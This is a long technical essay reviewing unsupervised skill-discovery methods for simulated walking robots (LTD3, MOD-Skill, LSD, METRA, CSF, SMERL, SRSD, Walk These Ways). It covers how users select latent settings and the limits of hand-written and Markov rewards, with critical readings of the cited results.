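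Osa and colleagues' diversity score would be low for such a small signal, because it compares differences in action with a fixed length scale. If the score were computed over 10,000 states, two walkers whose ankle torques differed by 0.02 would score about 0.0004. LTD3's walker scored 0.79, so its actions differed by far more. A vigorous tremor that barely moves the body could also produce a high score, but the pictures of the walker using one leg or two rule that out.

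The more joints a body has, the more ways a policy can signal its latent value through movements that are hard to notice. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated humanoid whose actions have 69 dimensions, and gives the vibration of separate body parts as an example of behaviour that is diverse but hard to use for anything. As a body gains joints, the number of possible movements grows exponentially, while useful movements make up a shrinking share of them.

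### A quadruped that stood still in different poses

*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measures how the posterior model's input affects this problem. Its method, MOD-Skill, trains a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, to perform 100 skills selected by a categorical z. The robot has no task, and its reward at each step is log q − log p(z), minus some hand-written penalties for effort and rough movement. When the posterior model recognises the skill perfectly, the reward before penalties is log 100 ≈ 4.61 per step.

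Three versions were trained with a single posterior model and a fourth with three models, each of which received a separate part of the robot's state. All four used the same kind of policy network.

| Input to the posterior model | Share of the measured range covered |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| Velocities and tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocities, tilt, joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
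| Three models: one for velocities, one for tilt, one for joints | 58.7% |

The single model with the full observation gained reward fastest but covered the least. Most of its skills were different stationary poses, since 12 joint angles are more than enough to distinguish 100 poses. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the reward rose without the variety they wanted.

With three models, the robot earns the average of their separate rewards. Suppose it stands still in 100 recognisable poses, one for each skill, and keeps its body level. The joint model gives 4.61 points. The other two give nothing, because velocity and tilt are the same for every skill and those models can only guess which one is running. The average is 1.54 points, a third of what a single model with the full observation would give. To earn the rest, the robot must also move and tilt differently from skill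 to skill.

To measure coverage, Cui and colleagues ran each skill for 20 seconds and recorded nine numbers: three for linear velocity, three for angular velocity and three for the direction of gravity relative to the body. They normalised each number, divided its range into 50 bins, and calculated the share of bins that contained at least one sample. They then averaged the nine shares. They report a relative improvement of 18.3 percent for the three models over the best single one, from 49.6 to 58.7 percent, which is a difference of 9.1 percentage points.

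The measure leaves out joint angles, so it cannot distinguish poses that share the same velocity and tilt. The score of 22.2 percent therefore shows that the robot seldom moved, but not that its postures were alike. The measure also treats each number separately and counts a bin as covered after a single sample. One skill that speeds up and slows down could cover as much of the velocity range as many steady gaits, and a stumble could fill bins that no usable gait reaches. Cui and colleagues give one figure per version and do not report the variation between training runs. The drop to 22.2 percent is large enough to be convincing, but the lead of 58.7 over 49.6 is less certain.

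In LTD3, it is mainly the task reward that discourages still poses. It does so only weakly for the humanoid, which earns most of its reward just by standing.

### Choosing which features count

In the MOD-Skill comparison, removing the joints from a single model's input more than doubled coverage. A common version of this remedy for walking robots gives the posterior model only the robot's horizontal position, so different skills have to take the robot to different places. Park, Choi and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Someone has to choose the features by hand, and the agent neglects every kind of behaviour that those features leave out.

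In *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) applied feature choice to gaits. They trained separate policies one after another instead of one policy with a latent input. For each finished policy, a second network learned to infer the action from the states before and after it, with some of the readings filtered out. Each new policy earned the task reward plus a bonus for actions to which the earlier policies' networks assigned low probability.

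The filter determines what can vary. If it removes nothing, the two states nearly determine the action, so policies have little room to differ. If it removes everything, any difference in action counts, even a twitch. Xu and colleagues removed the readings for one leg of the two-legged walker, so that policies could earn the bonus by using that leg differently. Plots of foot contact showed some policies hopping on both feet, some on one, and some in between, with no significant loss of performance. These plots are more direct evidence of distinct gaits than a score based on actions, but the designers had to decide beforehand that the legs should vary, which a latent input is meant to make less necessary.

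A designer can also specify what should stay the same. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a method called DUSDi, which increases the information that z carries about chosen variables and reduces the information it carries about the others. Such an objective might suit LTD3's hopper, whose speed changed along with its posture. It could reward differences in the knees and penalise differences in speed.

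Recorded movements can replace a hand-made list of features. Rho, Trinh and colleagues took 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. They first trained a network to map all the states in each recording to one direction in the latent space, with a different direction for each recording. They then trained the humanoid with DIAYN's reward, using this network to initialise the posterior model. The humanoid learned to imitate the recorded movements and perform variations on them. This method relies on having recordings of movements similar to those a user will want.

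The structure can also come from a demanding task. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained robots in one-on-one games such as boxing and air hockey against their own earlier versions. One policy chose among five or six skills every ten steps, and a second policy carried out the chosen skill and received both the game reward and a mutual-information reward. In their account, the game determines which behaviours emerge, and mutual information mainly assigns them to separate values of z. One gait can satisfy a reward for walking at 2 metres per second, but a game requires attacks, retreats and turns.

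### Rewarding distance

A different remedy changes the objective so that larger differences earn more. Park, Choi and colleagues derive theirs, Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery or LSD, from the variational lower bound on mutual information. A network φ maps each state to a point in the latent space, and d = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) is the change in that point between the start and end of an episode. If the posterior model is a Gaussian centred on d with a variance of 1, then log q is, apart from a constant,

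−½‖z − d‖² = d·z − ½‖d‖² − ½‖z‖².

The term d·z grows as d becomes longer and aligns more closely with z. The next term, −½‖d‖², penalises length, so the total is highest when d equals z and there is no benefit in going further. The last term doesn't depend on behaviour. LSD drops the penalty and keeps only d·z.

On its own, d·z would be easy to inflate, because φ could multiply its outputs by a million without any change in behaviour. LSD therefore adds a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast a function can change:

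‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

The latent change can now be no larger than the change in state. With a one-dimensional z = 1 and a state measured in metres, moving 1 centimetre gives a reward of at most 0.01, and moving 5 metres gives at most 5.

Categorical inputs are usually coded as 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the rest. With this code, the agent could earn reward on average by going to the same distant place for every category. LSD replaces each 0 with −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of categories. The codes then average to zero, so the average reward for going to the same place every time is also zero.

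Park, Choi and colleagues used LSD to train the simulated ant eight times with a two-dimensional continuous z. The ant travelled far from its starting point in almost every direction, while DIAYN's ant mostly held poses in place. The LSD ant also covered more ground than ants trained with versions of the older methods that used hand-picked position features.

LSD's distance measure still makes an assumption about which differences matter. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) points out that straight-line distance between states treats every number in the state equally. Changing the units therefore changes the result. For camera images, the distance between pixel values may have little to do with what happened in the scene.

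*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The constraint then limits the change in φ to at most 1 per step. This distance doesn't depend on units. METRA was the first method of its kind to learn varied locomotion for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images.

METRA's theory replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Both measures compare the actual pairing of states and values of z with a random pairing. Suppose that two equally likely values of z lead to two states a distance D apart. Turning one pairing into the other by changing the states requires moving half of the probability by D, so the Wasserstein distance is D/2. It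 is therefore 0.5 for two postures one step apart and 50 for two places 100 steps apart, while mutual information is log 2 in both cases. Other methods use the Wasserstein distance to compare skills directly. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that maximizes this distance between the states that different skills visit.

### Why distance favours travel over gait

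A large temporal distance between two states does not necessarily mean that the agent moves differently. If the two-legged walker received its position as part of the state, travelling 10 metres at 2 metres per second would take 625 steps. Switching from a hop to a walk might take half a second, or about 60 steps. An objective based on temporal distance would therefore favour different destinations over different gaits. Park, Rybkin and Levine intend this emphasis. They describe a two-dimensional latent space that captures running in every direction but not every leg pose.

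Leaving position out of the standard walker's observations creates another problem. LSD and METRA give the agent a reward of [φ(s′) − φ(s)]·z at each step, and these rewards add up to [φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)]·z. In a perfectly regular gait, the posture and velocities return to the same values after every stride, so the rewards over a stride add up to zero. The agent can gain reward by moving from its starting pose into a particular gait, but it gets no further net reward for continuing that gait.

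In the LSD experiments, for example, the learned φ had almost no correlation with the angles of the ant's leg joints, which have to swing back and forth for the ant to travel. Even when Park, Choi and colleagues increased z from two dimensions to as many as five, the ant's skills still differed mainly in direction of travel, and some went in the same direction.

LSD's categorical version produced more variety. With 16 values of z, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips, and the humanoid moved in several directions with distinct gaits. A distance objective can therefore produce different gaits, but it doesn't hold speed and direction constant across them.

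Several later methods add assumptions to correct these tendencies:

- *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) maps states onto a circle, so that skills can differ in how long each cycle takes. This suits gaits better than a reward that cancels over a stride.
- *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) uses METRA for the position of a four-legged ANYmal-D robot and DIAYN for how fast it turns. The combination worked better than either method alone, which fits the idea that distance suits travel and mutual information suits features with a limited range.
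- Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, build in rotational symmetry, because an ant walking north and an ant walking east may have the same gait. They prove that, when the environment and the distance are symmetric, at least one of the best solutions is symmetric too, so the restriction doesn't lower the best attainable score.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, consider distance-based skills better suited to reaching goals than to tasks that need varied body movements. They combine a reward for visiting new states with one for distinguishable skills. Rewarding only new states produced energetic but similar movements, while weighting distinguishability heavily produced static postures. No fixed weight gave both variety and activity, so they made the weights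 depend on z, and some values of z now produce calm behaviour while others produce vigorous movement.

Dependence on position can also make z less reliable for a user. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a METRA agent from a fixed starting point, then moved that point. The same z produced different paths because the policy had learned to respond to the agent's coordinates. Their method, GenDa, gives the policy a compressed state that leaves out the information φ already captures, which is often the position. It also recalculates the z attached to old recordings as φ changes, since a value of z can change meaning during training.

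### Can mutual information do as well?

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion that METRA's success requires abandoning mutual information. They analyse separately how METRA trains φ and how it rewards the policy.

METRA's theory limits the change in φ at every step, but its algorithm enforces the limit only on average. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this on the ant, where the average squared change settled at 0.988 while individual values varied widely. They also proved that training φ this way approximates maximizing a contrastive lower bound on mutual information. A contrastive objective gives a high score to a movement paired with the z that produced it and a low score to the same movement paired with a random z. When they replaced METRA's objective for φ with this bound, the ant performed just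 as well.

METRA rewards the policy with only the first term of the contrastive bound. Suppose z is either −1 or 1, and let d be the change in φ in the direction of z. The bound for that movement is then d − log cosh d, where the second term accounts for random values of z, and the policy's reward is d.

| Change in φ, d | Full bound, d − log cosh d | METRA's reward, d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
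| 1 | 0.566 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 10 |

The full bound levels off at log 2, so beyond a certain point a larger movement adds almost no reward. METRA's reward omits part of the bound and keeps growing. Zheng and colleagues call the omitted part an anti-exploration term, and it has the same effect as the penalty on length that LSD drops.

Their method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ with the full bound but rewards the policy with only the first term. Over ten random seeds, it performed roughly as well as METRA on most of six simulated tasks, although METRA was slightly better at making the humanoid reach goals. When they added the second term back to the reward, so that the policy maximized ordinary mutual information, CSF failed to discover skills on the ant. It also failed when they replaced the product of z and the change in φ with other ways of scoring a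 match.

These results suggest that mutual information works well for training φ but isn't enough alone, because the policy needs a reward that keeps growing with the size of the movement. Zheng and colleagues describe that reward as a lower bound on the information that transitions carry about z minus the information they carry about the change in φ. This connects METRA to the older theory, but it doesn't solve the problem with DIAYN's reward or the log q term in LTD3.

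Their experiments also measured how much ground the agents covered and how well they reached goals or cleared hurdles. None held speed and direction fixed and compared the gaits, so the results don't show whether CSF or METRA would give a user more distinct ways of walking at 2 metres per second.

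## How a user finds the setting that gives the wanted behaviour

The walker from Osa and colleagues hops on one leg when z1 is about 0.9, but another training run might assign hopping to −0.9 or to the other dimension. With a two-dimensional input between −1 and 1, reversing either dimension or swapping the two gives eight arrangements of the same gaits, all with the same return and mutual information. Five categories can be ordered in 120 ways. A user therefore can't use notes about one trained agent to choose settings for the next, even if both have learned the same gaits.

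### What useful control requires

Research on assistive robots offers criteria for judging such a control. Some people with physical disabilities steer a robot arm with seven joints using a joystick with only two axes. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, trained a network on demonstrations to turn a joystick input into movements of all the joints, so that one axis might carry a cup across the table while the other tilts it. The user changes this input from moment to moment, whereas LTD3's z stays fixed for an episode, but both kinds of user have to learn what an unlabelled input does. The paper sets three criteria:

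- Controllability: for any two states in the demonstrations, some sequence of inputs takes the robot from one to the other.
- Consistency: the same input has a similar effect in nearby states, on a measure that suits the task, such as the tilt of the cup.
- Scaling: larger inputs cause larger changes in state.

*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) later added the criterion of conditioning, meaning that the effect of an input may depend on the situation. For example, pressing down should stab a piece of tofu when the fork is above it, but not when the fork is far away. A latent-conditioned policy can meet this criterion because it receives the state along with z.

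The 2021 paper also states that consistency and scaling together make the mapping Lipschitz continuous, so that its output can't change abruptly. The formal definitions don't guarantee this, so smoothness has to be a separate requirement. Suppose an arm's speed equals the joystick input up to 0.5, and the input plus 1 above that. The same input has the same effect everywhere and larger inputs cause larger movements, so the arm meets both criteria. Yet its speed jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 as the input passes 0.5.

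When a policy holds z fixed for a whole episode, useful control requires a setting that produces the wanted gait and does so again from a different starting pose. Nearby settings must also produce similar gaits, and a setting must have the same effect when the robot or its surroundings change.

A control can do well on one criterion and badly on another. In one of the 2019 simulations, a five-jointed arm had to move its hand along a wave using a single input. A linear mapping was the most predictable, with a straight line explaining 99 percent of the variation in how far the hand moved for a given input, but it often could not bring the arm to its goal. Two networks that took the arm's state into account were slightly less predictable, at 94 and 95 percent, but their average distances from the goal were 5.6 and 11.1 percent of the linear mapping's.

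Even with a good mapping, someone has to work out which direction does what. In the 2019 study, Losey and colleagues rotated the learned dimensions by hand until up and down on the joystick matched pouring and straightening. By 2021, they had replaced this step with a second network that learns each user's expectations from a few questions, because one person may expect pressing right to stab the tofu and another may expect it to cut. Two disabled adults who regularly eat with assistive arms tested learned latent actions. They cut tofu and assembled a dessert faster and more accurately than with a standard joystick mapping. Osa and colleagues did not test LTD3 with users, so it is unknown whether people would find its settings easy to learn.

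### Trying each setting and keeping the best

A user can also choose a setting without understanding z at all. In few-shot adaptation, the agent runs one episode at each of several settings in a changed environment, and the user keeps the setting with the highest return. Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL this way with five categorical values. They trained a half-cheetah to reach a goal 3 metres away, and a walker and a hopper to move forward, then changed the environment in one of three ways:

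- They put an obstacle of varying height in the agent's path.
- They pushed on one joint for a few steps near the start of the episode.
- They switched off some of the motors for up to 100 steps.

After trying each policy once, they ran the best-scoring one five more times to measure its performance. These extra runs matter because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck.

SMERL matched or beat ordinary SAC on all three bodies and all three kinds of change, whether SAC had one policy or five to choose from. Training on the simple sum of task reward and diversity reward was less reliable, but it beat SMERL when the walker's motors failed. In most of the tests, every method failed when the change was large enough.

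The half-cheetah's returns in one training run show why having a choice helps. The reward is minus the distance to the goal, so returns closer to zero are better. Standing still for all 500 steps would earn −1,500.

| Size of push | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 | 5 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 | 5 |
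| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 | 1 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 | 3 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 | 3 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 | 2 |

Policy 3 is the worst of the five without a push but by far the best at a push of 500, so a user who kept only the policy with the highest training return would have discarded it. At a push of 900, the best policy does only slightly better than standing still, and the choice of policy hardly matters.

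The obstacle was a weaker test for this body. In the same run, policy 5 was best at every obstacle height up to 0.5, with returns between −68 and −74.

Kumar and colleagues also define the changes that their approach should handle. The best policy for the new environment must have been nearly optimal in the old one, and it must produce the same movements in both. A blocked path through a forest qualifies if a slightly longer path remains open. A change to the agent's own body falls outside the definition, because a policy will rarely move an altered leg exactly as it moved the original. Their proof also assumes that z has at least as many values as there are nearly optimal policies, and five values are too few for a walking robot.

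### Walkers with altered legs

Osa and colleagues nevertheless used changes of this kind to test LTD3. They trained walkers with normal legs, then shortened one lower leg or the other, and in two of the four tests they also moved the opposite knee up or down. Each agent had 25 episodes to find a good setting. Agents with a categorical input tried each of its 25 values once, while those with a two-dimensional continuous input tried 25 random values. The researchers then ran the best setting for five more episodes, and repeated the procedure for five training seeds.

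The table gives average returns and their standard deviations. For comparison, a walker that holds 2 metres per second for a full episode gets a return of about 3,000.

| Altered walker | LTD3, categorical | SMERL, categorical | LTD3, continuous | SMERL, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lower leg shorter | 1,520 ± 948 | 803 ± 198 | 1,361 ± 1,041 | 664 ± 305 |
| Orange lower leg shorter | 1,685 ± 964 | 1,051 ± 665 | 1,585 ± 876 | 657 ± 504 |
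| Red lower leg shorter, orange knee lower | 804 ± 953 | 510 ± 355 | 361 ± 112 | 389 ± 237 |
| Orange lower leg shorter, red knee higher | 1,091 ± 783 | 874 ± 453 | 800 ± 566 | 721 ± 424 |

LTD3 has a higher mean than SMERL in seven of these eight comparisons, and a higher mean than SAC-DIAYN in all eight. The exception is the third walker with a continuous input, where SMERL averaged 389 and LTD3 361. Both scores are very low, since a walker moving at 2 metres per second earns 361 points in about one second.

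Osa and colleagues report that LTD3 beat both baselines "with statistically significant differences", but they don't name a test. If the published spreads are over the five trained agents, the figures don't support this claim. Under Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with unequal spreads, no single gap is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the two clearest gaps have p-values of about 0.08. Treating all 25 final episodes as independent would make LTD3's lead over SMERL look significant on the first two walkers, but not on the other two. It would also be wrong, because the five episodes from each agent share the same training.

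LTD3's 15 wins out of 16 still favour it, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests because all four tests used the same trained agents. The results also vary so widely that a user with one trained agent might get a walker that copes well or one that falls almost at once. Osa and colleagues attribute this variation to chance, since a training run may or may not produce a gait that suits the altered legs.

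LTD3 averaged lower with the continuous input than with the categorical input on all four walkers, although a continuous input offers unlimited settings. Two features of the test limit what it shows about choosing among settings. The altered walkers earned the usual Walker2D reward, which has no speed cap, so the selection favoured fast gaits as well as stable ones. Osa and colleagues also don't report how an ordinary TD3 agent performs on the altered legs, so their results don't separate the benefit of choosing among settings from the benefit of a sturdier policy.

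### How the number of trials grows

Trial and selection works for two dimensions but soon becomes impractical with more. Suppose the wanted gait occupies one-fifth of the range in each dimension. A grid with five evenly spaced values per dimension is certain to find it, but needs 5^d trials for d dimensions. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 25 random settings, the number used in the LTD3 test, produces the gait.

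| Dimensions of z | Trials in the grid | Time on a real robot, at 8 seconds each | Chance with 25 random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 seconds | over 99% |
| 2 | 25 | 3 minutes | 64% |
| 3 | 125 | 17 minutes | 18% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 36 days | 0.006% |

For two dimensions, the 25 trials in the LTD3 test would have been enough to search a full grid. That search would have found such a gait every time, instead of about two times in three.

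The number of trials grows much more slowly if each dimension controls a separate feature, because a user can then adjust one dimension at a time. At five trials per dimension, eight dimensions take 40 trials. This was possible with LTD3's hopper, where each dimension controlled one knee, but a user can't rely on such a separation.

### Labels from people during training

Another approach uses human labels to give part of z a meaning during training. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) describes a method called SRSD, in which a person looks at short segments of behaviour while the agent practises and labels each one with a type, such as running or a backflip, or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. In the walking experiments, z has 32 numbers, and the last four specify one of four types. The agent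 earns a reward when the network recognises the specified type in its behaviour, and also for exploring and for making skills distinguishable. A user can afterwards ask for a backflip by name and use the other 28 numbers to select among different backflips.

Most of what an untrained agent does is irrelevant, so asking a person to label random segments would waste their time. When the program chose segments at random, only 2 percent of the hopper's labels named a relevant type. SRSD instead sorts segments by predicted type, discards those predicted to be irrelevant, and asks about similar numbers of each remaining type. With this method, more than half of the labels were relevant for each body.

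Earlier methods asked people which of two segments they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues prove that such comparisons become less informative as the number of types grows. If half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over four types, a label has a 50 percent chance of naming a relevant type. By their formula, a comparison has an 11 percent chance of being informative about the type in question. With 16 types, the chance is still 50 percent for a label but falls to 3 percent for a comparison. The result depends on the program choosing the type before it draws the two segments. Choosing the type based on the segments could produce better questions.

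In the main experiments, a program simulated the person and gave 1,400 labels for each agent. On four simulated bodies, SRSD usually beat methods that used no human feedback. After further training on each task, it also beat a preference-based method, but its lead was less certain before that training. Even with only 40 labels, it did better than a similar method that used none.

These comparisons give an unfair advantage to the methods with feedback. The relevant types were the test tasks themselves, and the simulated person judged behaviour by those tasks' reward functions, so SRSD received information about the tests that the methods without feedback lacked. The results show that labels can steer what an agent learns, but not that real people can supply equally good labels.

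The test with real people was much smaller. Hussonnois and colleagues gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. The agent was a point moving in a flat room, and the four types were regions for it to reach. The people and the simulator disagreed on 30 percent of segments, partly because people often accepted a path that ended just outside a region. The agent's skills still looked similar to those learned from simulated labels. Labelling gaits would probably take longer, since a person can judge a path from one picture but needs a video to judge a gait.

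### Searching for a stated return

If a user can state a preference as a number, a program can search for the setting. In *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026) trained simulated robots with different weightings of goals such as speed and energy use. They kept about 500 policies for each environment, taken from throughout training and including poor ones. An encoder network then learned to compress a sample of a policy's states and actions into 32 numbers, and a decoder learned to reproduce the policy from those numbers. The decoder is a latent-conditioned policy, with the 32 numbers as its z.

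An additional training term places policies with similar returns close together, and further networks predict the returns from z. To find a policy, the program starts at some z and repeatedly adjusts it using the slopes of these predictions. In one example, the half-cheetah began with a forward return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000. The target was a forward return of 6,000 with an energy return no lower than −3,000. The program first moved z until the prediction met the energy limit, then moved along that limit towards the target forward return.

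The search runs no episodes, so it depends entirely on the predictions. These become unreliable far from the policies used in training, and an unrestricted search moved into regions where predicted and actual returns diverged. Li and colleagues prevented this by letting z move only in directions along which nearby training policies differ.

They tested the search on 100 requests for the half-cheetah.

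| Training method | Requests solved, according to the predictions | Average error in forward return when run | Average breach of the energy limit when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Without random variation in the encoder | 62% | 12.4% | 3.6% |
| Without arranging policies by return | 11% | 40.8% | 44.1% |

The 98 percent is the share of searches that succeeded according to the program's own predictions. The actual error of 11.7 percent, or about 700 points on a target of 6,000, is a better guide to what a user would get. The last row shows how much the search depends on the arrangement of z. Trying every combination of five values in each of 32 dimensions would take about 2 × 10²² trials, but a program can follow slopes in 32 dimensions if they lead in a useful direction.

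This search would not help someone choose between LTD3's hop and its two-legged walk, because their returns can be nearly equal. Li and colleagues note that their method can use other measurements of a run, such as average speed. The share of time each foot spends on the ground would be a natural measurement for gaits, but the user or designer would have to think of it.

### Naming the gait parameters beforehand

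Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, take the opposite approach to LTD3 and decide what every setting means before training begins. Their policy for a four-legged robot receives commands for speed and turning, along with eight numbers that describe how to move:

- Three numbers set the timing between pairs of feet. For example, (0.5, 0, 0) is a trot and (0, 0.5, 0) is a bound.
- The other five set the stepping frequency, the height and pitch of the body, the width of the stance, and how high the feet swing.

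During training, the program draws these numbers at random and penalises the robot for departing from them. The total reward is the task reward multiplied by exp(0.02 × the sum of the penalties), where each penalty is negative. If the sum is −10, the robot keeps 82 percent of its task reward. The total reward is never negative, so the robot can't gain by falling over to avoid penalties.

Each named setting needs a carefully designed reward term. For stance width, Margolis and Agrawal use an established rule from robotics to adjust the target position of each foot for speed, turning and timing. They do this because a fixed distance between the left and right feet would penalise the robot for moving its feet sideways in a fast turn.

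The robot trained only on flat ground, and an operator then adjusted the settings while it walked elsewhere. On slippery ground, it failed to sprint with a low stepping frequency but succeeded with a high one. On stairs, it needed a low frequency and a high foot swing. The gait that had worked for sprinting failed under shoves to the legs, which a low swing and a wide stance helped the robot withstand. As with SMERL's policies, no single setting was best everywhere. But the operator could guess what to change, because a robot that catches its feet on a step probably needs to lift them higher.

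Margolis and Agrawal reject learned diversity as a way to give users control because the resulting behaviours might not be useful and "are not human tunable". LTD3's hopper is a counterexample to the general claim that users can't tune learned behaviours, but LTD3 doesn't guarantee that they can. Margolis and Agrawal instead penalise their robot whenever its foot swing differs from the command.

The methods divide the work differently between training and use.

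| Method | What training needs | What the user does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and selection | A task reward | Runs 5 to 25 episodes and keeps the best |
| Labelled types | 40 to 1,400 labels | Names a type, then tries variations |
| Stated returns | About 500 policies and their returns | States a target and any limits |
| Named parameters | A reward term for each parameter | Sets each parameter directly |

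Trial and selection needs the least preparation, but it can run automatically only if the score reflects the user's preference. A user who just prefers the look of one gait has to watch the episodes. Named parameters remove that work, but a user can't select a gait with them if the designers didn't think to describe it.

Users of LTD3 could get some of the benefit of names by measuring the gaits after training. For a two-dimensional z, they could run a grid of 25 settings once and record features such as speed and foot contact. They could then look up a setting by these features instead of watching every gait again. They would have to repeat the measurements for each newly trained agent, and perhaps after any change to the robot's body.

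## What hand-designed rewards leave undetermined

Designers who give a robot named gait parameters have to write a reward term for each one. Osa and colleagues suggest that a latent input avoids this kind of work. After describing the hopper's knee settings, they say it is "challenging to manually design the reward function" that would produce a specific one of these gaits.

A hand-designed reward could fail to single out one gait for three reasons. Many policies may be optimal for the task reward, a reward that picks out the gait may exist but be hard to write, or no reward of the standard form may be able to express the requirement. The first reason applies to the hopper's gaits and the second may too, but a reward of the standard form can express them.

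### Breaking a tie between two gaits

Suppose a walker can hold 2 metres per second either by hopping, with the second foot never touching the ground, or by walking, with that foot down half the time. If the reward ignores effort, each gait earns 3,000 points over a full episode. A designer who prefers the walk could add 0.01 points for every timestep in which the second foot touches the ground. The walk would then earn 3,005 points and the hop 3,000, so a bonus of less than 0.2 percent is enough to make the walk score higher.

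The effort penalty in Osa and colleagues' reward already breaks most exact ties. If the squared torques add up to 2 per step for the hop and 3 for the walk, the hop earns 1 point more per episode, and the contact bonus has to exceed 0.002 for the walk to score higher. Their premise that many policies reach the highest return is therefore only approximately true of the walker.

A small bonus changes which gait earns the most reward, but the agent may not learn that gait. An agent that already hops well has to go through clumsy half-walks to gain 5 points, and a single fall on the way loses far more than that. The designer wanted a walk, but the bonus rewards contact between the second foot and the ground, so a shuffle that keeps that foot down all the time would earn 3,010 if it could hold the speed.

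### A reward for one gait exists, but someone has to write it

In theory, any single gait is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this holds for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. One such reward gives 1 point whenever the agent takes the action the desired policy would take, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, a skill at a corner of the polytope of possible behaviours is optimal under some reward.

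The matching reward doesn't help a designer who doesn't have the gait yet, because its formula contains the gait's policy. It would also guide training poorly, since a hop that looks identical but uses slightly different torques would earn nothing. Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, in which a reward has to rank all policies correctly and not just put the right one first. In a complex task such as robotics, they argue, training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish better from worse among imperfect ones.

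A designer needs a short formula based on things the simulator measures. For the hopper, the obvious attempt is to subtract w × (knee angle − target angle)² from the reward at every step, but the designer must still choose the weight w. The hopper earns 1 point a step for staying upright and up to 1 more for speed. If hopping swings the knee smoothly by 0.5 radians either side of the target, the average squared error is 0.125. With w above 8, the penalty exceeds the whole speed reward, and the hopper scores higher by standing still with its knee at the target angle. If w is 0.1, the penalty is only about 0.01 points a step, which gives the hopper little reason to change how it moves.

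An intermediate weight might work on the first try or take weeks to tune. Osa and colleagues didn't compare LTD3 with a hand-written gait reward, so their experiments provide no evidence either way.

### Requirements that no standard reward can express

A standard reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such rewards can express every task. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the set if, from the start state, all the acceptable policies earn the same return and every other policy earns less. They proved that some environments have sets of policies that no Markov reward can express.

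A simplified walker shows why. It lands on its left and right feet in turn, and at each landing it keeps the knee either stiff or bent. The user will accept two stiff knees or two bent knees, but not a limp. The state is the foot that is landing, and the knee position doesn't affect later landings. The reward is then four numbers: LS and LB for a stiff or bent left landing, and RS and RB for the right.

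| Left knee | Right knee | Acceptable? | Reward per stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff | Stiff | Yes | LS + RS |
| Bent | Bent | Yes | LB + RB |
| Stiff | Bent | No | LS + RB |
| Bent | Stiff | No | LB + RS |

The rewards for the two acceptable gaits add up to LS + LB + RS + RB, and so do the rewards for the two limps. If both acceptable gaits earn 10 points a stride, the limps also average 10, so at least one limp earns 10 or more. No choice of the four numbers can therefore rank both acceptable gaits above both limps. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the right-foot numbers by a constant.

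Abel and colleagues give the mirror-image example, with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. They also consider a looser criterion, which lets acceptable policies earn different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Rewards can express some additional sets of policies under this criterion. For instance, if the user objects only to two stiff knees, a reward of 1 for each bent landing gives the acceptable gaits 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0. Under the strict criterion, the three acceptable gaits would have to tie, and by the arithmetic of the table the fourth would then tie with them.

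Rewards also fail in a less interesting way when two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, because no reward can then separate their returns. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the agent starts at a fixed point and its moves are reliable, this is part of the reason no reward can fully capture the task. A policy that goes up from the start but would turn right in a column it never reaches earns as much as one that would go up everywhere.

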